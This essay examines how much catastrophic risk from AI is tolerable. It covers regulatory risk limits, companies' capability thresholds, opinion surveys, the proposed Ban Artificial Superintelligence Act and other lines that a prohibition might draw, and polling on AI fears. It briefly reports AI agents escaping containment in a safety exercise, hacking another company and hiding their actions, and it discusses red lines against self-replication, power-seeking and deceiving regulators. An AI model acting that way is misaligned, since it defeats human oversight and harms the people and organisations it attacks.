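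In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues gave 76 people in Oregon, members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses, a list of 30 activities and technologies that included smoking, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Each participant rated either the risks or the benefits of every item, then judged whether its current risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be.

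The participants thought that most of the 30 items were too risky as they stood, which conflicts with the view that society has already found the right balance. They also rated each item on nine characteristics, such as whether people choose the risk and whether they can control it. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers could reduce them to two factors. One was dread, which was high for risks that could kill many people at once and that nobody seemed able to control. The other was unfamiliarity, which was high for new risks with delayed or poorly understood effects. The participants rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on nearly every characteristic. Americans who rated much the same list almost 40 years later ranked the risks in almost the same order, and dread mattered even more to them.

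Advanced AI probably scores high on both dread and unfamiliarity. That would explain why someone might accept much less risk from AI than from cars, and why hearing that cars kill more people might not change their mind.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, present such surveys as a way to approach the question "How safe is safe enough?" One weakness is that respondents who want a technology to be ten times safer don't have to pay for it. Few people understand well the difference between a risk of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. And a regulator who followed people's dread might spend a fortune on preventing one death in a reactor while neglecting cheap improvements to roads. But it is reasonable to care about who bears a risk and whether they had a choice, which a count of deaths leaves out.

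In *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, Cole and Withey (1981) doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold for risk. Ale (2014) concluded in *Better science does not make decisions easier* that specialists had become much better at estimating risks, but that this had not settled which risks were acceptable.

### Limits that regulators use

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published numerical limits on risk in 1988, after the inspector at a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear reactor asked it to say what level of risk was tolerable. It regards a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as unacceptable in all but exceptional cases, whatever the benefits. It regards a yearly chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk between those levels is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as is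 reasonably practicable, which means the operator must add a safety measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there. Over 30 years, that is 0.3 expected deaths. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, removing the risk is worth £600,000. The owner would have to spend £700,000 on a device that removed it, but probably not £50 million.

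The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defined its safety goals in 1986 by comparison with other dangers. For people living within about a mile of a reactor, an accident there should add no more than 0.1% to their existing risk of accidental death. For people within ten miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Americans at the time had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal allows an added risk of about 5 in 10 million a year. The cancer goal allows about 2 in a million a year. Starr and the HSE also started from the risks people already ran, and the HSE's limit for the public was close to the chance of dying on the road.

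These limits cap the risk to each individual, regardless of how many people are exposed. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* illustrates this with a car whose technical faults give each owner a 1 in 100,000 chance of death per year. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, one owner will die every hundred years on average. If it sells 10 million, 100 will die every year, although each owner's risk is the same.

For this reason some countries also limit societal risk, the chance of an accident that kills many people at once. Dutch officials first developed their guideline for filling stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas and later extended it to other sites with dangerous substances. If F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents at a site that kill N or more people, the guideline is

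F(N) ≤ 10⁻³ / N²

For ten deaths, N² is 100, so the limit is 10⁻³ / 100 = 10⁻⁵, or once in 100,000 years. Because the number of deaths is squared, the guideline permits an accident that kills 100 people only a hundredth as often as one that kills ten.

| Deaths (N) | Highest frequency per year | Equivalent to once in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years |
| 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million years |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion years |
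| 8 billion | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | 6.4 × 10²² years |

The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009) found that European practice had converged on limits of this size, along with a limit of 1 in a million per year on the risk to any individual member of the public. Britain is an exception. The HSE considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year, whereas the Dutch formula sets the limit at 1 in 2.5 million. The two figures have somewhat different legal roles, but a 500-fold difference between neighbouring countries suggests that neither follows from the science alone.

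The last row of the table, which covers everyone alive, is useless as a guide to AI. The period it gives is more than a trillion times the age of the universe, and no test or argument could show that a technology was that safe. Officials wrote the guideline for local accidents and never meant it to cover human extinction.

The British limit for individuals can at least be applied to AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if capabilities advance rapidly by 2030. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. If exactly a tenth died in such a catastrophe, each person's chance of dying in one would be 10% × 10% = 1%. Spread over 75 years, that is about 1 in 7,500 a year, which is above the British limit of 1 in 10,000.

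But by the same calculation, a 0.5% chance that AI kills everyone by 2100 comes to only 1 in 15,000 a year, which falls within the tolerable band. An operator who had done everything practicable to reduce the risk could go ahead. Most people would find that hard to accept, since nobody would survive to recover or learn from the mistake.

### Why AI companies measure capabilities instead

AI has no accident record from which to calculate the chance of a catastrophe, and experts disagree on how one would unfold. Suppose a test shows that 20% of beginners can complete a step in making a virus when a model helps them, compared with 5% without it. To estimate deaths, one would also need to know how many people would try, how many the company's safeguards would stop and how far the virus would spread. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises starting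 with a few defined scenarios, because models that cover every possible scenario are extremely difficult to build.

When AI researchers give a probability of disaster, they often mean it more loosely than an engineer would. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that a 10% estimate inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Hardly anyone would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. Uncertainty about the figure isn't reassuring either, since an airline that couldn't say how often its planes crashed wouldn't be allowed to fly them.

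Companies avoid the problem by using capability thresholds instead of measured risk. A capability threshold is a stated ability of an AI system that triggers safeguards or a halt. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that frontier AI developers usually decide what is acceptable this way, whereas conventional safety management looks at how likely and how severe a harm is.

Many AI organisations also judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds compared with a baseline, but they choose different baselines. If the baseline is whatever rivals have already released, ten successive models could each add a little danger and pass, even though together they add a lot.

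Governments had hoped for something closer to a risk threshold. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, promised to define the point at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below it. They also agreed to publish these thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. The commitments were voluntary, and each company could choose its own limit.

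Most of what the companies published concerned capabilities. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), as of October 2026 the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all defined capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and controls on deployment. In OpenAI's April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives a beginner meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" threshold, which covers unprecedented routes to severe harm, OpenAI must have safeguards even during development.

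OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It does not state what probability of such harm is too high, so the definition fits a model with a one in a million chance of killing thousands of people as well as one with a one in ten chance. This is partly why *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework only 16% for setting a risk tolerance.

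A threshold's effect also depends on what a company does when a model crosses it. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Its thresholds still trigger safeguards, but in February 2026 it removed the commitment to pause unilaterally, on the grounds that stopping alone would achieve little while less careful rivals carried on. The argument has some force if the rivals are close behind, but every leading company can make it about the others, and if they all act on it, none will stop.

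Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a wider retreat that July. It also noted that the institute behind the assessment has long wanted aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns.

### What chance of catastrophe people would accept

Many polls ask whether people worry about AI, but very few ask what probability of disaster they would accept. One exception is the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, a study of 933 Australians. *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (University of Queensland, 2026) dates the study's technical report to November 2025. Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. About half would not accept even a 1% risk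 of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lives by 20 years. Eighty percent supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported delays of as long as 50 years.

Noetel's headline compares expected deaths. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000, or roughly five full airliners a day. But the 600,000 is an average over a catastrophe that may never happen, so it is misleading to call it the level of risk that Australians "currently face". The comparison may still be a fair way to express what the forecasts imply, if one believes them.

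The aviation question is less informative than the other two because it didn't involve giving anything up. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of the sample wanted aviation-level safety but did not rule out a 1% risk of catastrophe. These people may have pictured a faulty product when they answered one question and a trade-off affecting the future of the world when they answered the other, so they were probably not being careless. The question about delay is the most useful for policy because it specified a sacrifice, although respondents who don't expect much from advanced AI may have thought the sacrifice was small.

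American security professionals were more divided. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that invited 350 of them through professional networks and received 111 responses between April and July 2026. Respondents were asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. 35% set the limit below 1%, and 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who would accept a risk of 20% or more. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

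The same survey asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the survey with funding from the Future of Life Institute, announced that a majority of national security experts put the risk at or above their own limit. That majority was 61% of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents. Some of those 34 chose the same range for both questions, so only about 25 people clearly thought the risk was higher than society should accept.

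That is still a remarkable view for 25 security professionals to hold about a technology their government is trying to lead in. But they were recruited through personal contacts and may have been unusually interested in AI's dangers, so their answers can't be taken as the profession's views, let alone the public's.

### Who should choose the number

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, object that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They cite Starr's view that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. They say elected representatives and regulators set America's earlier safety limits through broad deliberation, with advice from experts. This somewhat overstates how democratic the process was, because appointed officials whom few voters could have named wrote the American and British nuclear limits.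 But those officials did not own any reactors, and they consulted the public and answered to elected governments.

Companies can reply that they know their models best and that governments have not proposed a numerical limit. A company's own limit is better than none, and it can give a legislature a starting point. But companies have a financial interest in lenient limits, and only 23% of the Australians in Noetel's survey trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

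Economists would calculate the limit by weighing the risk against AI's potential benefits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks how high a probability of AI doom a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster growth. In a simple version, the future is worth U without advanced AI, V with it if all goes well, and zero if humanity dies out. The planner should accept a probability of extinction p if (1 − p)V is greater than U, which means p must be less than 1 − U/V. If AI would make the future 25% better, V is 1.25U and the limit is 20%. If it would make the future 1% better, the limit is about 1%.

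This gives people who oppose strict limits their best argument, because it counts the harm done by delay. It also shows how much depends on V, which nobody knows. Many people would deny that a planner may risk everyone's life because the average outcome is favourable, especially if some of those people object to the risk. The people at risk would include citizens of countries that have no say in the decision. Australians, for example, would gain little from an American limit based on the benefits of American leadership.

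Letting voters decide would not by itself produce agreement. If half the public rejects a 1% risk, that half will think a legislature's 1% limit is too high.

The legislature would also have to decide whose risk estimate to compare with the limit. The estimates in *The Economics of p(doom)* range from below 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to about 10–25%, from the heads of some AI companies. With a limit of 1%, every company could continue if the legislature used LeCun's estimate, but those company heads would have to stop if it used their own.

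## What a prohibition on dangerous AI would cover

A legislature could avoid arguing about probabilities by banning some AI outright, but it would then have to define what it was banning. Existing laws and proposals base their restrictions on particular uses of AI, particular abilities, an amount of computing power or a whole kind of system.

### Lines around uses

The European Union's AI Act, a law from 2024, mostly regulates AI according to what people do with it. Article 5 contains the outright bans, which took effect in February 2025. Nobody in the EU may sell or use AI to:

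- manipulate or deceive people into choices that cause significant harm
- exploit people's age, disability or poverty to the same end
- score people on their behaviour or personality, if they then suffer disproportionate treatment or treatment in an unrelated part of life
- predict whether someone will commit a crime purely from a profile or personality traits
- build facial recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
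- work out the emotions of employees or students, except for medical or safety reasons
- infer someone's race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality from biometric data such as their face
- identify people in public places in real time for the police, except in cases such as a search for a kidnapped child or an imminent terrorist attack

In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to extend the EU's ban on certain AI systems to cover those that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse.

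Bans on particular uses of AI are fairly easy to apply, because a product's purpose usually appears in its contracts and advertising. In the EU, an employer may use software that detects when a lorry driver is getting tired, but not software that identifies annoyed workers for a call-centre manager. The same model could power both products, and the EU does not need to ban the model.

A ban on particular uses restrains people who intend those uses, but it does little about a system that does something nobody asked for. The AI Act also exempts military and national security uses. It exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market as well, so a company whose model escaped from its laboratory during a test would not violate Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices.

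### Lines around abilities

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants, who included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed on five red lines:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This includes building other systems that are at least as capable. Otherwise, people could lose track of how many systems were running, or of what they could do.
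- No system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence. A system that controlled enough money or computers could become hard to switch off.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No system should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
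- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines. A model that could fool its inspectors would make every other test worthless.

The line on power concerns a system's behaviour, while most of the others concern its abilities. A regulator can test for an ability before release but may see a behaviour only once the system is running. "Unduly" also needs interpretation, since an AI agent that asks for access to another server to finish its work has increased its power a little.

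The biggest weakness of these lines is the difficulty of measuring whether a model has crossed them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed American framework for frontier AI and found no agreed way to evaluate self-improvement, loss of control, or even the ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. Under the framework, a federal centre would develop the tests later, together with the companies whose models it would be testing. Tests are also better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one, because a model that doesn't help a tester design a nerve agent might have helped if asked differently. The scientists in Beijing anticipated some of these problems and wanted testing methods in place before models came close to the lines.

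### Lines around computing power

Computing power is much easier to measure. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in their frontier AI laws. Developers may still build models above these thresholds, but they have extra duties if they do.

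A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that it processes in training. Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is nearly four times the European threshold and well under the American one.

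The developer can calculate the total number of operations before training begins, and an inspector can check that figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10,000 of them need about 29 days to reach 10²⁵. A training run of that size is hard to hide from anyone who can see how much electricity it uses. Sanders's earlier bill would halt the construction of new data centres, which is even easier to see, but it would not restrict what developers train in existing ones.

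The number of operations used to train a model is only a proxy for its ability, and the relationship between the two keeps changing. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 5 × 10²⁴ in two years, half the European threshold. Developers can also improve a small model by training it on a stronger one's answers, or improve a model's results by giving it more computing time when it is in use. Neither adds much to the training total. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models cross the threshold, and lowering it to catch dangerous models will catch even more harmless ones.

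### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill would ban a kind of system. They announced it on 3 September 2026 with a short summary, and Sanders introduced the full text in the Senate on 23 September. A bill in Britain also seeks to ban superintelligent AI, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

The definition of superintelligence changed between the summary from Sanders and Casar and the bill text. The summary defined it as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill text instead covers a system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

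Suppose a regulator tests a model on 100 representative tasks, and it beats people at 40, equals them at 30 and does worse at 30. Under the summary, the model is illegal because it matches or exceeds human performance on 70 tasks, which is surely a broad range. The later definition doesn't cover it, because it doesn't beat people at most of the tasks. Both versions also leave room to argue about which people to compare the model with, since a model can beat the average adult at chemistry and still lose to every chemist.

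Under an alternative test in both versions, a system also counts as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity or, in the full text, the destruction of humanity. Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says that a narrow model that could design a pathogen, but was not otherwise very clever, might qualify. That seems doubtful, because the model would also have to carry out the plan.

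The bill also bans systems that might lead to superintelligence, so the narrower definition of superintelligence matters less than it seems. The bill lists six "precursor characteristics" that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including inside a company.

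The list resembles the one scientists wrote in Beijing but is stricter in places. The Beijing scientists would let a system improve itself if people approved and helped, and they would prohibit deception only when it misleads designers and regulators about the other dangers. The stricter list rules out any system that can deceive humans, which would include a model that can bluff at poker.

Work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems whose training takes 10²⁵ operations or more, would stop at once. According to Stan, it could resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

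The department would be cabinet-level and advised by a board of AI experts. It would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence abroad. The bill would make it American policy to use tools such as export controls for the same purpose.

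The pause would end once the department had its staff and its rules, even if nobody had shown that advanced AI had become controllable. A president who disliked the pause could end it quickly by appointing lenient officials. A Senate that refused to confirm a secretary might keep it going for years.

**Penalties.** People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A court could also dissolve a company that broke the law. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so an executive who ignored clear signs that a system had a banned trait could be guilty without having intended to build such a system.

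The sponsors present the legislation as a way to hold companies to their word. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says that Meta had promised to "stop development", and OpenAI to "halt further development", if their systems became too advanced for them to operate safely.

**Support and prospects.** Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Some people who fear superintelligence did not endorse it. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

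Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before that Congress ends in January 2027. In November, Casar proposed a narrower version for the next Congress, a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might win some Republican support.

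### One model, five answers

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president thought Astra could qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. Whether Astra would be legal under a ban depends heavily on where the ban sets its threshold.

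| Line | Would forbid | Would allow | Leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Using Astra for a banned purpose, such as reading employees' emotions | Building it, selling it and nearly every other use | How far OpenAI must go to stop customers misusing it |
| IDAIS red lines | Astra itself, if it can cross a line | Astra, if it can't | Most of the answer, until somebody agrees on the tests |
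| EU and state computing thresholds | Nothing, provided OpenAI does the required testing and reporting | Training and release | The exact total, which OpenAI keeps to itself |
| The Act's definition of superintelligence | Astra, if it beats people at most tasks | Astra, if it only equals them | Which people, and which tasks |
| The Act's precursor list | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying it, if it has one listed trait | Systems with none of the traits | How much faster research must go to count as "greatly" accelerated |

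Astra might cross some of the IDAIS lines, although that row looks blank. In July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they were doing. Astra came out later and is presumably at least as capable. However, the cyberattack line requires serious losses, and OpenAI could dispute whether the model could cause them by itself. As a precaution, OpenAI has also treated its leading models since 2025 as if they had reached its "High" threshold for biology, and has relied on safeguards to block dangerous help. The Beijing statement doesn't specify whether an ability counts if safeguards block its use.

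Under the summary of 3 September, OpenAI's president came close to admitting that Astra is a banned superintelligence, which it would be if it matches people across a broad range of tasks. Under the text of 23 September, Astra would have to outperform people to be banned.

Ganglani thinks no existing AI meets the Act's definition of superintelligence, while Reason thinks the Act would outlaw what frontier companies build today. Both could be right, because Reason is referring to the Act's ban on precursors to superintelligence. Reason has the stronger point about what would happen in practice. The sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", and the Act lists automating AI research as a trait of precursors. By the sponsors' account, then, Astra would be illegal to possess even if it isn't superintelligent.

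Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he seemed enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. The bill would probably not cover a hospital's program for reading scans, because it needs far less than 10²⁵ operations and can't hack anything. But most of what people now call AI runs on large general models, and the precursor rule has no minimum size.

### When the dangerous ability is the useful one

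The most serious objection to banning certain abilities or kinds of system is that dangerous abilities and useful ones are often the same. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank repair it or help a thief exploit it. A model that understands how a virus escapes the immune system can help design a vaccine or a worse virus. Speeding up AI research also speeds up research on controlling AI. A law that removes the ability removes both uses. ITIF (2026), a think tank that opposes the Act, makes this case and argues that more capable AI could bring medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families.

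The objection is strongest for abilities in biology and AI research, where demand is large. It is weaker for the ability to resist being switched off, which no customer wants. Banning that ability would do little harm if engineers could remove it without damaging the rest of the model.

One reply is licensing. Governments decide which laboratories may keep anthrax, and a regulator could likewise let a vaccine institute use a model that it would not allow on the open internet. thezvi's *RTFB* discusses a model bill from 2024 that combined permits with risk classes and hardware monitoring. A more recent discussion draft from Rep. Trahan's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, provides for independent organisations to verify developers' safety work. Licensing preserves the benefits of a dangerous model, but the model still exists, and a thief can copy it far more easily than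 steal anthrax from a laboratory. Licensing would also concentrate a very powerful technology among whoever the government trusts.

Another reply is to make developers prove that a model is safe. The model could then keep its knowledge of viruses as long as the safeguards around it worked. But testing can provide only limited proof. Suppose testers try 3,000 times to get instructions for a weapon and fail every time. If the attempts are independent, the testers can be 95% confident that the chance of success is below about 1 in 1,000. If people make 100,000 attempts after release, as many as 100 could still succeed. Real attackers may also be more inventive than the testers, which would make even this figure too optimistic. Somebody would also need to set the tests. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would create an evaluation programme in the Energy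 Department, which might eventually supply some of them.

A prohibition can also cover acts rather than systems, as Article 5 does. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from Sen. Blackburn's office, takes a related approach by giving developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. Banning acts avoids the objection almost entirely, because the law can forbid weapon design while keeping vaccine design legal. But making a biological weapon is already a crime. The worry is that AI might let more people commit that crime, or might do something terrible without any person deciding to, and the threat of prison doesn't deter a machine. A court can compensate a user who received bad medical advice, but the worst outcomes may leave no survivors to compensate.

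The form of control should probably depend on the harm. Banning acts works well where the damage is limited and the courts can deal with it afterwards. Licensing suits abilities that are valuable to some users but deadly if others misuse them. An outright ban makes most sense for a system that nobody could use safely, which is how Sanders and Casar see superintelligence. Their list of precursors goes much further than that reasoning supports, since it treats a tool for finding software flaws the same way as a machine that could overthrow a government. Their best defence is that regulators can stop only the early steps, because it would be too late once the machine exists.

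### What a vague word can hide

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has defended the Act's use of a contested term. According to Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition for the bill, he points out that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. That's true, and "reasonable care" is one example. But people who violate this law could face 20 years in prison, and American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. An engineer would probably struggle to judge whether a project "could lead to" superintelligence.

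A vaguely worded prohibition can win more support than a specific one. Suppose that of 100 voters, 30 want to stop machines that could escape human control and 40 want to stop the chatbots that they think are taking jobs today. All 70 may support a ban on superintelligence, but the two groups have different machines in mind. If the bill covers only systems that could overpower humanity, the 40 get nothing they wanted. If it covers today's chatbots, the 30 may object because they use one at work. Neither version has a majority, although 70% supported the ban. The two groups want different limits, which is a deeper disagreement than having different reasons for the same limit.

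A vague term can still be useful early on, because it lets people with different fears discover that they all want some limit and gives a legislature a reason to start drafting. The disagreements then emerge when the details are written. Sanders and Casar had publicity and support for a ban before they published the text. Its definition of superintelligence covered less than the summary did, and its list of precursors probably covered more than many supporters expected.

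Casar's skinny bill would run into the same problem sooner. He said that until people have better control, they can't let recursive self-improvement go "unabated". Reason reported that METR attributed most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress to the company's use of AI in its research, so some form of what he wants to stop is already under way. A ban might cover only a model that redesigns itself with no human involved, or it might stop a programmer at Anthropic from asking Claude to fix a bug.

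## What people in different countries fear from AI

People who support a ban on superintelligence, or who tell pollsters that AI worries them, may be picturing very different machines. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. Answers to questions about "AI" therefore probably reflect people's feelings about products they can already use more than about the systems that Sanders and Casar want to ban.

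### Growing worry in the United States

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that, of 3,488 adults surveyed in late June, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

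In 2021 only 37% were more concerned. Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became famous, and the overall figure has hardly changed since. But between 2023 and 2026 the share who were more concerned rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Other pollsters get lower figures because they ask different questions. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 39% thought AI did more harm than good, 9% thought it did more good, and 52% chose "equal amounts". The 39% is up from 31% in 2025, but only back to its 2023 level. Young adults are again the exception, with 47% of those under 30 now seeing more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024.

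The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult US citizens in February and March. It found that 42% expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years, while 17% expected a positive effect.

Young adults are also the most likely to use AI, so unfamiliarity can't explain their worry. Many users seem to like AI products but worry about the technology's future. In Pew's February survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it, yet 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years.

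### Jobs, privacy and control

Most Americans expect AI to cause job losses. In Gallup's survey, 79% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs within ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. When Pew asked about the next 20 years, 71% expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024. People are less pessimistic about their own jobs. In the Annenberg survey, 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

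About seven in ten people told Pew in February that AI would make their personal information less secure, and only 3% thought AI would make it more secure. Many people also fear losing control of AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These percentages don't show which fear is greatest, because pollsters asked people to predict how AI would affect jobs and data, but asked how they felt about its threat to human survival. Someone may be certain that AI will leak their address and not care much, or may think extinction is unlikely and still want a law against systems that could cause it.

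Americans also have hopes for AI, mostly in medicine. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to benefit medical research, 19% the economy, and 5% relations with China.

Most Americans also distrust the institutions that would limit AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten were not confident that companies would develop it responsibly. Even so, 65% in the Annenberg survey thought the government had regulated AI too little, as did 43% of the small group who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country.

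### Excitement and nervousness in 32 countries

In a 2026 Ipsos poll across 32 countries, an average of 51% of people said that products and services using AI excited them, and 50% said that such products and services made them nervous. According to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the same people increasingly feel both. That makes compromise easier to imagine, because a person with mixed feelings may accept a limit that leaves the useful products alone.

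Countries differ widely from those averages. In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62% of Britons were nervous and 29% were excited, eight points fewer than in 2025. Ipsos groups Britain with other anxious English-speaking countries: the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. The research institute Stanford HAI (2026) lists the Southeast Asian countries of Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore among the most optimistic in the world, and reports that more than 80% of respondents there expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years.

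There are several compatible explanations. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, a report on its 2025 survey, links excitement to people's economic outlook. People who expect to share in growth have more reason to welcome a technology that promises it. Ipsos also suggests that Britons may be disappointed because AI hasn't lived up to its publicity. That could explain why fewer Britons are excited, but not why so many are nervous, since disappointing products don't usually frighten people.

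Polling methods may explain some of the gap. Online panels in poorer countries tend to miss people with little schooling, who may feel differently about AI. People in different countries use rating scales differently, and some give higher ratings whatever the question. Results also depend on which question pollsters ask. The Pew study *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found more people concerned than excited internationally, whereas Ipsos found the two feelings about equally common.

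### A choice between safety and innovation

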